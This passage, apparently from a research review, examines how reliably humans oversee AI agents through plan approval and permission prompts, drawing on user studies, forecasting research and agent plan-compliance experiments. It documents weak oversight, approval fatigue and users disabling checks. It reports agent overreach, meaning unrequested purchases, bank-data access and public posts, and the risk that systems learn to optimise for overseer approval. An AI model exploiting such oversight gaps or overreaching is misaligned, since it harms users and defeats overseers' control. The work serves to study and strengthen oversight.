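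This is what one would expect from people who can't tell sound plans from flawed ones. They change some of each, and changing a plan that already has the top score can't improve it and may make it worse. When most of an agent's plans are sound, such an overseer could do more harm by editing plans than by approving them all. Across all six tasks, success rates ranged from 47% for people who could only edit plans to 56% for people who could also correct the agent's actions, but He and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups.

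Reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented the failures in the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, and 81% of the first group trusted it, but only 6% of the runs succeeded. After approval, the assistant had to pick one of several itineraries, and it usually picked one that didn't match the request. Participants who could check each action raised the success rate to 23%, but most of them still let the wrong itinerary through, even though they could have compared it with the request.

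In an experiment with 48 people reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming an agent's progress at intermediate steps, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%, and about 81% of participants preferred it. The paper attributes the advantage to catching and redoing mistakes early. This is a reason to add checkpoints to a long plan, but it is not evidence that users' confirmations are accurate.

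### Rejections and approval fatigue

Despite the trust figures above, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The 39% rate is evidence that users scrutinize plans, because users who approved plans without reading them would not reject two in five. Anthropic did not report how the approved plans turned out or how the rejected ones would have, so the rate is not evidence that users judged the plans accurately.

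The same rejection rate can go with very different success rates among approved plans. Suppose 60 of every 100 plans are good and the overseer rejects 39. If the overseer approves all 60 good plans and one bad one, 98% of the approved plans will succeed. If the overseer approves all 40 bad plans and 21 good ones, only 34% will succeed. Real users surely fall between these extremes.

Approval of permission prompts has been tested directly for accuracy, in the experiment where paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. The dangerous commands appeared only in the text of the prompts, so approving them never ran anything dangerous. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The likelihood ratio of an approval, which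 compares how often testers approved safe and dangerous commands, was therefore at most 1.20 early on and 1.05 later.

The drop is the clearest measurement so far of *approval fatigue*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to what they approve after many requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since poor human performance strengthened its case for an automatic check.

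People's behavior outside the experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they accepted 97%. At some point, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A high acceptance rate is not a fault in itself, because most commands are harmless, but an overseer who has switched the prompts off can't catch the rare harmful command.

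*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the command. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often review fails or how often it prevents damage.

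In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely than others to often approve actions without reviewing them closely. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that warning overseers about past accidents will make them more careful.

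This problem affects plans less than single commands, because an agent may present one plan for every few dozen commands and a plan usually explains what the commands are for. But fatigue can still affect plan review. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to repair AI plans that could contain errors, run them and obtain the correct answer to a question. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. The participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later in their sessions, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, they grew tired and accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

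The participants were experienced users of language models who said they were in the habit of checking, so simple ignorance is unlikely to explain the decline. The researchers had also expected richer editing tools, such as commands for merging steps or rewriting part of a plan, to produce better plans, but participants made slightly better plans with the basic tools. With only 13 people, that difference may be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that a more elaborate interface makes up for weak judgement.

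### Approving actions beyond the request

One experiment shows that users' approval can carry information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls *overreach*. They included buying travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions and announcing the trip publicly.

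Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Users in one group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule could allow the action, forbid it, or make the agent ask.

| | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the agent asked | All overreach carried out |
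|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the unrequested ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Their decisions raised the share of necessary actions from 61% of those proposed to 79% of those carried out, but they still approved an average of 2.8 of the seven unrequested actions.

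The contrast with the currency trades probably arose because overseers needed different knowledge. People only had to compare an action with their own request to recognise overreach, and a plain description showed what the agent would do, including the amount or recipient. Recognising the flaw in the currency plan required knowing how the assistant processed the plan's steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. An approval screen can help users recognise overreach by stating consequences plainly, but to help them recognise flaws like the one in the currency plan, it would have to supply facts about the system that most users don't have.

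In the second group, the model allowed eight necessary actions without asking, so only three of the ten actions that reached the user were necessary. The completion rates imply that users approved about 89% of those three, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, not far below the first group's. But because only 30% of the requests were for necessary actions, just 45% of the actions users approved were necessary. An overseer who sees only the doubtful cases can therefore judge almost as well as before and still approve more bad requests than good ones.

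The group that set rules did worst, although its members had already thought about what the agent should be allowed to do. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Selection could explain part of this, because someone who forbade all access to private data never saw a prompt about it, which left the remaining prompts to more permissive people. But it can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4% of all overreach still went ahead even when automatic refusals are counted, as in the last column.

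Yan found no firm explanation for the difference. Some people in the third group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

Participants' general intentions predicted their later approvals poorly. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an agent to handle examples of each kind of action. Yan then looked at cases in the third group where people had said "never" to an example but had set a rule that made the agent ask. When the matching action came up, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control did not indicate that a design protected them well.

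Approving overreach is not always a mistake. An action is labelled overreach if it goes beyond what the user originally asked for, but a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance they hadn't thought to request. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless, while only 21% approved the public post. Without the airport call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32% and the likelihood ratio rises to 2.9. Participants weren't risking their own money or messages, so real users might be more careful, though they might also become less careful after weeks of similar requests.

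### What makes a plan appealing

The features that make people prefer a plan are not necessarily the ones that make it work. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how people choose between plans for repairing damage that an agent has already done. In one scenario, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' details to a public channel and must remove the file and tell the right people. In the preference study, 230 people with programming skills read descriptions of harmful incidents and compared a total of 1,130 pairs of AI-written recovery plans. They rated each plan on eight features and chose the one they would want the agent to carry out.

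The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the ratings of the other seven stayed the same. Their model gives every feature a weight β. If two plans differ by one point on that feature alone, the chance that people choose the higher-rated plan is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

A plan rated higher for speed (β = 0.258) or for focus on the central problem (β = 0.249) had about a 56% chance of being chosen. A plan rated higher for comprehensiveness (β = −0.319) had a 42% chance, so people tended to choose the less thorough plan. The rated likelihood of success had almost no effect of its own (β = −0.023). A plan rated higher on it had a 49% chance of being chosen.

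That last number is a problem for anyone who relies on approval to pick plans that work. The participants had written down how likely each plan was to succeed, but adding those estimates did not improve the prediction of which plan they chose. Similarly, the experts who reviewed research proposals scored how good a success would be and gave little weight to its probability.

People may, however, judge a fast, focused plan likely to succeed because it is fast and focused, in which case the effect of expected success would show up in the analysis as an effect of speed and focus. The margin of error runs from about a 45% to a 54% chance, so a small effect is also possible. The rated likelihood of success mattered more in some technical settings, such as managing an AI platform.

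Preferring a faster plan is also not necessarily a mistake. When private data is exposed in a public channel, a quick, narrow fix may well be better than a thorough one, and a longer plan has more steps that can fail. In every incident, an agent had already caused harm. The same people might prefer a thorough plan for a job where nothing has gone wrong yet, such as moving a database. They also agreed only slightly with one another. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, the agreement score was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One person's choice of plan is therefore a poor guide to what another would choose.

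Li and colleagues did not carry out the plans in these pairs, but they tested whether the preferences were useful. They trained a small model on the choices and used it to select one of ten candidate plans for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The agent then worked through 50 simulated incidents, and people rated recordings of the results. The ratings imply that people would prefer the agent with the selected plans to the same agent without the planning stage 67% of the time.

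Much of that gain may come from writing and comparing several plans, even without a model trained on human choices. When another AI model selected the plans using a written list of the eight features, viewers preferred the result over the basic agent 61% of the time. The model trained on human choices did only slightly better than this alternative, with an expected preference of about 56% based on the ratings. The viewers also judged the recordings by much the same features as the plans, and were told to favour the faster agent when two achieved the same result. The test is therefore some evidence that people's choices among plans predict which results people will like, but weaker evidence that they predict how completely the agent repairs the damage.

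## How well people forecast the results of plans in other fields

Tests of AI plans have been small, but researchers have compared tens of thousands of forecasts about human plans with the results. These larger samples give a better idea of how well a competent overseer can predict results.

### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

Forecasting an experiment is a lot like approving a plan, because the forecaster reads a description of something nobody has tried yet and the result is measured later. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested more than 200 academic experts this way. Participants scored points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 incentives such as payment per point, delayed payment or a donation to charity. The experts saw the average score under three of the incentives and forecast it for the other 15.

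The average of all the experts' forecasts was close to the real scores and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with this kind of experiment did not correlate with accuracy. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) reports that professors were off by an average of 169 points, PhD students by 171 and undergraduates by 187, on scores of around 2,000. The experts were better than the non-experts at forecasting scores but no better at ranking the incentives, and ranking is the skill an overseer needs when choosing among plans.

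A simple rule predicted the results about as well as a typical expert. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew straight lines between the three known results and used them to predict the rest, as if people cared only about the rate of pay. The economists lost their advantage because they overestimated psychological effects. They expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

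Bowen found the same optimism in four other sets of forecasts. Three of them are about *nudges*, small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do.

| What the forecasters judged | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 programmes to raise gym attendance | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | One extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 text-message campaigns for flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more |
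| 126 trials run by US government nudge teams | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 points |
| 44 repeats of published psychology studies | 76 psychologists | 54% chance of success | 32% |

In the first three cases, predicting no effect every time would have given a smaller average squared error than the scientists' forecasts. In the fourth, giving every study a 50% chance would have been more accurate than the psychologists' forecasts.

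Judges can be too optimistic about every programme and still rank them correctly, but the judges in the gym study failed to predict which programmes would work best. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) reports that 45% of the programmes clearly raised attendance, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. However, the programmes' effects were all small and close together, so the judges had little to detect, and picking the wrong programme would have made little difference to attendance.

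Forecasters who rank results in the wrong order can also be seriously mistaken about how people behave. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets and counted how many were returned. Economists expected people to return 69% of the wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Their forecast for the $94 wallets was accurate, but they expected the return rate to fall slightly as the amount of money increased, and it rose.

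Individual examples like this one can mislead, because people tend to retell the surprising ones. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers with more than 41,000 forecasters, and found that some ways of combining forecasts picked the better of two policies more often than guessing would. The best evidence on typical accuracy comes from a website where researchers post planned studies for others to forecast. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. The forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, more confident forecasters were less accurate, and expertise in the study's field made no difference.

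### Grant scores and later output

Reviewing a grant application is even more like approving a plan, because the reviewers read a long proposal and their scores help determine whether the work goes ahead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has reviewed applications this way on a huge scale, and the conclusions of two analyses of its records seem to conflict.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, counted the publications, citations and patents that came from more than 130,000 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with reviewer scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, grants were also 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent for each ten-point worsening in score. Scores still predicted results when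 Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that a CV would not have shown them. An overseer who reads an agent's plan should likewise learn something about its chances beyond the agent's past success rate.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better), because the NIH now funds few applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, so the better-scored of two grants would be more productive roughly 53% of the time.

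Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a useful prediction. Citations vary enormously among grants with the same score, so a 15% difference in the average can be real and still be a poor guide to any one grant's citations. The difference is useful to a funder that supports thousands of projects, but hardly helps someone choosing between two well-scored applications.

The other part is the range of scores each analysis covered. Reviewers may be good at telling strong applications from weak ones but unable to rank the strong ones, and Fang and colleagues mainly tested their ability to rank strong applications. Li and Agha covered a wider range, but they too had only funded grants, so neither analysis fully tests the decision to fund or reject an application. Statistical methods can correct for a restricted range, but they require assumptions about the unfunded applications.

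Citations are also a doubtful measure of research success, and using them may make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Still, reviewers' weak ranking of the top applications appears in more than one dataset. *Research Funding*, an essay that argues for a modified lottery, cites similar results from more than 400 grant renewals at one NIH institute and 1,492 grants at another. If reviewers can screen out weak applications but can't rank the rest, it makes sense to hold a lottery among those that pass a first review.

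### Product ideas that teams chose to build

Software companies learn the results of their plans much faster. In an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company shows a change to some randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. A team's decision to build the change amounts to a forecast that it will help, and teams usually know their product well.

Most ideas that technology companies test don't have the intended effect. In experiments at Microsoft summarised by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things significantly worse. Other reported success rates are often lower. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, lists 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix in *Designing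 AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth*. In AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club*, Kohavi recalls that only 20 of 250 ideas for improving search at Airbnb worked.

The success rate among approved plans depends on the base rate as well as on judgement, so a low rate doesn't show that product teams have no judgement. Microsoft's success rate of one in three is odds of 1 to 2. If teams were three times as likely to build a good idea as a bad one, the odds before they chose were 1 to 6, so only 14% of all their ideas would have worked, and their judgement more than doubled the success rate. If they chose at random, 33% of all ideas would have worked. The published figure is consistent with both cases. GrowthBook attributes Microsoft's higher rate partly to the work that went into refining ideas before any test, and a mature product may have few easy improvements left.

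Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing rejected ideas, which companies rarely do. Bing ran one such test almost by accident. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a 2012 idea for changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. The change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority and nobody worked on it for months. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on such experiments, reports that when Bing finally tested the change, revenue rose dramatically without significantly harming users' experience. One case can't show how often good ideas are wrongly rejected, but it does show how much revenue a company can lose by rejecting one, and that loss would have gone unnoticed without the test.

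Even a measured result can be wrong. GrowthBook calculates that when only 10% of ideas work, 22% of the apparent successes are false positives. Anyone who compares overseers' judgments with measured outcomes has to allow for errors in the outcomes too.

### Cost and time forecasts for large projects

The *planning fallacy* is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take and how much they will cost, even when they know that similar plans ran over. Building projects are notorious for this, and Flyvbjerg, a professor of planning, names the Sydney Opera House as the record holder. It opened ten years late and cost 102 million Australian dollars, 15 times the estimate, even though the design had been scaled down.

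Forecasts of benefits can be just as poor, though this depends on the kind of project. *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, reports that benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 58% for rapid bus lines and 34% for rail. Forecasts for roads, bridges and power plants were fairly accurate. The researchers warn that they had few cases for most types of project.

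In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg attributes inaccurate forecasts to optimism bias, where planners believe their overly optimistic estimates, and to strategic misrepresentation, where they deliberately skew the numbers to get the project approved. *Reference class forecasting* is meant to counter both by looking at how similar plans turned out before considering the details of the plan itself.

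Suppose an agent estimates that a database migration will take ten hours, and the company has records of ten earlier migrations. They took 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0 times as long as planned. Eight of the ten took no more than 1.8 times the estimate, so an overseer who wants about an 80% chance of finishing on time should allow 18 hours. The overseer doesn't need to know what will go wrong this time, because the earlier delays include time lost to problems that nobody foresaw.

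The United Kingdom has required the method for major public projects since 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* compares 107 major projects and finds that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after its introduction. Other changes in the same years may have contributed. Larger budgets also reduce overruns even if the projects cost exactly as much as before. This still helps an overseer, who needs a realistic estimate of a project's cost to decide whether to reject it. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. One difficulty is choosing the class. For a planned migration, the class of all software changes may be too broad to be informative, while migrations of payment tables at one company may provide only two cases.

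### What separates good forecasts from poor ones

Averaging several judges is the cheapest improvement, and its limits are easy to work out. Suppose all the judges share a bias *b*, and the rest of each judge's error varies independently with variance *v*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* judges is then

$$b^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

Adding judges reduces only the second term. Bowen's figures for bias and squared error allow a rough calculation for the three sets of nudge forecasts.

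| Squared error | One forecaster | Average of five | Average of very many | Predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| Flu messages | 64.2 | 17.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Nudge-team trials | 54.6 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 7.5 |

Averaging the forecasts of five judges would have removed almost three quarters of the error for the flu messages. It would have barely reduced the error for the gym programmes, because nearly everyone was too optimistic by a similar amount. Even an unlimited number of judges would not have beaten a forecast of no effect in any of the cases, although the flu figures have wide margins of error. The true gains would be smaller, because real judges read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so they share more than a constant bias. This is consistent with *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which notes that a crowd's advantage over a randomly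 chosen member is often modest.

Groups of researchers can forecast with some accuracy whether published findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 studies would replicate. They answered surveys and traded in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if the study replicates and its price serves as a probability. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) reports average accuracy of 66% for the surveys and 73% for the markets. If the forecasts were equally accurate for studies that replicated and studies that failed, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7. Approval with a ratio of 2.7 would raise a plan's chance of success from 50% to 73%, which is useful, but more than one in four approved plans would still fail.

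Past accuracy is a better reason to trust someone's forecasts than their professional title. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well too, and identified a group of "superforecasters". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports the same pattern in a large forecasting tournament, where the top 2% of forecasters typically stayed in the top 2%. The best forecasters in the tournament had training in probability, worked in teams, and spent more time revising their forecasts.

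The evidence that feedback and repetition improve forecasts is weaker than people usually assume. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than average, but repeat forecasters in general were not. Among forecasters of the nudge-team trials, those who had run more than five such trials were less over-optimistic than those who had run none by 1.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experienced group still guessed 2.2 points too high. Product teams get feedback within weeks, yet most of their ideas still fail. Feedback may teach people how often ideas work more than it helps them predict which ones will.

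People can also ignore feedback. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were too optimistic about a field trial, and learning that a pilot had found no effect did not change their forecasts. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant. Showing overseers the results of a trial run may therefore not make approval safer.

A more reliable remedy is to correct the forecasts afterwards with the base rate. If earlier forecasts averaged $\bar{x}$ and the results averaged $\bar{y}$, a new forecast *x* becomes

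$$\bar{y}+k\,(x-\bar{x})$$

where *k* is how much the results have risen, on average, for each one-point rise in the forecast. If the forecasts carry no information, *k* is 0 and every plan gets the base rate. For the nudge-team trials, the averages were 5.0 and 1.6 points. With an assumed *k* of 0.3, a forecast of 10 points becomes 3.1. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the 53,000 forecasts, recommends a similar approach: combine even a small crowd, shrink the result toward a realistic benchmark, and give more weight to people with a good record.

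The details of a plan can make forecasts more accurate than the base rate alone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the plans for economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, always predicting zero had an average squared error of 0.040, predicting the average effect found in the other papers had 0.035, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 0.021. Vivalt did not ask people the same questions, so the study doesn't compare their accuracy with the models'. It does show that written plans contain a good deal of information about results, and that poor human forecasts aren't entirely due to the results being unpredictable.

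### What carries over to AI plans

Overseers are probably too optimistic about AI plans too. Bowen suggests that people concentrate on what is in front of them, such as a message telling gym members they are "gritty", and forget other things that affect whether someone goes to the gym, such as the weather and work schedules. An overseer reading a six-step migration plan may likewise concentrate on the steps and forget a billing script that also affects the outcome. Averaging judges' forecasts and tracking each judge's record should also help with AI plans, since the benefits depend more on the judges than on who wrote the plan.

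Success rates from these fields do not carry over to AI plans, and each kind of AI plan needs its own base rate. Predicting that a nudge will do nothing is often right, because people's habits are hard to change, but the same prediction about a coding agent's plan is usually wrong, because computers mostly carry out the instructions they are given. Overseers have an advantage over railway planners in finding these base rates, since an agent may carry out hundreds of similar plans in a month and leave a record of each. However, a new model can suddenly make that record out of date.

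Even specialists' impressions of what AI can do are a poor substitute for such a record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group would succeed, and 7% did. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, but only 5% succeeded. Superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of experts in biosecurity or virology.

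AI plans differ from human plans most in how they are produced. Human planners also seek approval, sometimes through strategic misrepresentation. But a grant applicant learns from a handful of rejections over a career, whereas a developer can train an AI system on many thousands of human judgements. The record of human forecasting therefore comes from plans that were optimized less heavily for approval. If an AI system has learned to produce whatever overseers find convincing, its overseers may not be able to match the likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 from human forecasting.

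## Why an approved plan can still fail

An overseer can understand every line of a plan and still get a bad result. The agent has to follow the plan, the steps have to produce the intended result, and the plan has to cover what the user needed. Suppose each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then only about 73% of approved plans would succeed (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), plus a few where the agent succeeds by departing from a bad plan.

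### Whether agents follow the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers ran four models, all from 2025 or earlier, with this plan, with six variations of it, and with no plan.

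They scored each run for compliance with the plan:

$$\text{compliance}=\sqrt[3]{\text{coverage}\times\text{order}\times\text{fidelity}}$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Order is the share of planned phases that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity starts at 1 and falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has skipped half the plan, so its coverage and order are both 0.5. With a fidelity of 1, it still scores 0.63 overall, so even an agent that scores 0.75 could still have skipped much of the plan.

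With the standard plan repeated every five steps, average compliance was about 0.91 for Devstral-small, 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.71 on the bugs it fixed and 0.42 on the others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

Two of the models followed the standard plan significantly more closely on the bugs they fixed than on the ones they didn't fix. This doesn't show that following the plan causes success, because a run that breaks down early completes fewer phases. Changing the plan is a better way to test whether it affects success.

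| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | Fell for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Remove the reproduction test | Fell for all four |
| Remove validation | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run the project's existing tests at the start and end | Fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
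| Add a summary of changes at the end | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing the bug | Rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3, fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Rose for all four |

An overseer who deletes a step from a plan can't assume that the agent will leave it out. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote reproduction tests even when the plan no longer mentioned them, and Devstral-small still reproduced bugs before patching them when the plan put the patch first. These habits were useful here, but they would be dangerous if the overseer had deleted the step to prevent harm. The shortened plan omitted the step but didn't forbid it, so an explicit ban might work better.

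Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan hurts an agent more than having no plan. If so, an overseer who removes a useful step may leave the agent worse off than one who gives it no plan. But the evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is hard to interpret. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format on 349 of 497 tasks. It did so on 413 tasks when the only change was a harmless summary added at the end, so these errors may have little to do with the plan's quality.

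The standard plan also did some harm. With the plan, each model consistently failed to fix between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed without one. In the cases the researchers inspected, the model following the plan had written an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Writing such a test first is good practice, but it does harm if the agent can't write a correct one. An overseer therefore has to know what the agent does well, as well as what a skilled programmer would do. Some of the fixes made without a plan may also have come from memory, since the bugs are public and the models may have seen the solutions in training.

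Compliance with plans was 13% lower on average on a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training, although that comparison covers only 31 tasks. Agents may therefore depart from plans most often on unfamiliar work, where the overseer also has the least experience. But departures are not always failures. The people who carried out the research proposals changed some details but still tested the original ideas.

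SWE-agent's plan is a general one written by people, and an agent may follow a plan more closely if it wrote the plan for the task at hand. Newer models also seem to follow at least simple instructions very reliably.

### Whether the plan determines the result

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested newer models with pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information the agent should look up first. For example, one plan for choosing a hotel checked ratings first and the other checked prices first. Both lookups were useful, and neither order changed the business records. In one experiment, agents worked through complete tasks in simulated shops and airlines, three times with each plan and three times with none.

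| Tasks and model | Shift in first lookup between the two plans | Success without a plan | Success with plan A | Success with plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 points | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2 points | 75.6% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| Retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 points | 84.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.9 points | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
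| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 94.9 points | 61.5% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 points | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |

Switching plans almost completely changed what the agents looked up first, but it had no clear effect on whether they finished the task. Having a plan rather than none changed the success rate by −6.7 to +5.1 points, and all 12 of the 95% intervals include or touch zero. The differences in success rate between the two plans ranged from −7.7 to +5.1 points. In the airline tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash processed about 50% more text with a plan than without one.

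This result is less surprising because Li and colleagues deliberately chose lookups that could be done in either order. The order of steps matters much more in a migration, where deleting the old column before copying its contents would destroy data. With only 13 to 15 tasks per group, the intervals are also wide enough to include real benefits or harms. But the experiment shows that an agent can follow a plan almost perfectly without becoming noticeably more successful.

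It can also be hard to tell how much a plan influences an agent. In a larger set of retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Switching from the A-first plan to the B-first plan changed its behaviour by almost 91 percentage points, but removing the A-first plan changed it by only six, because the agent usually looked up item A first anyway. Concluding from the smaller change that the agent ignores plans is a mistake that Li and colleagues call the default trap.

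An agent's default choice can depend on trivial details. When the researchers reversed the list of a customer's orders or reservations, the share of runs that began with item A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points if the agent had no plan. When a plan named the item, the list order made no difference. An overseer who approves a plan that doesn't specify such a choice may therefore be leaving it to incidental details such as list order.

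Even a good plan fails if the agent can't carry out its steps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated planning errors from execution errors on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. They gave agents plans based on experts' notes about the essential stages of each task. With these plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. An overseer who approved only plans of this quality would still have seen 64% to 83% of them fail, depending on the model. In a more extreme example, the travel plan for Japan was correct but succeeded in only 6% of runs.

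The errors were often basic. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. These were small, cheap models from 2025, and current agents are much better at using websites. But small error rates still add up over a long plan. GPT-5 nano completed every step in 38.5% of the expert-based plans, which had about three steps on average. If steps fail independently, that corresponds to a success rate of about 73% per step. At 95% per step, a six-step migration would still go wrong about a quarter of the time.

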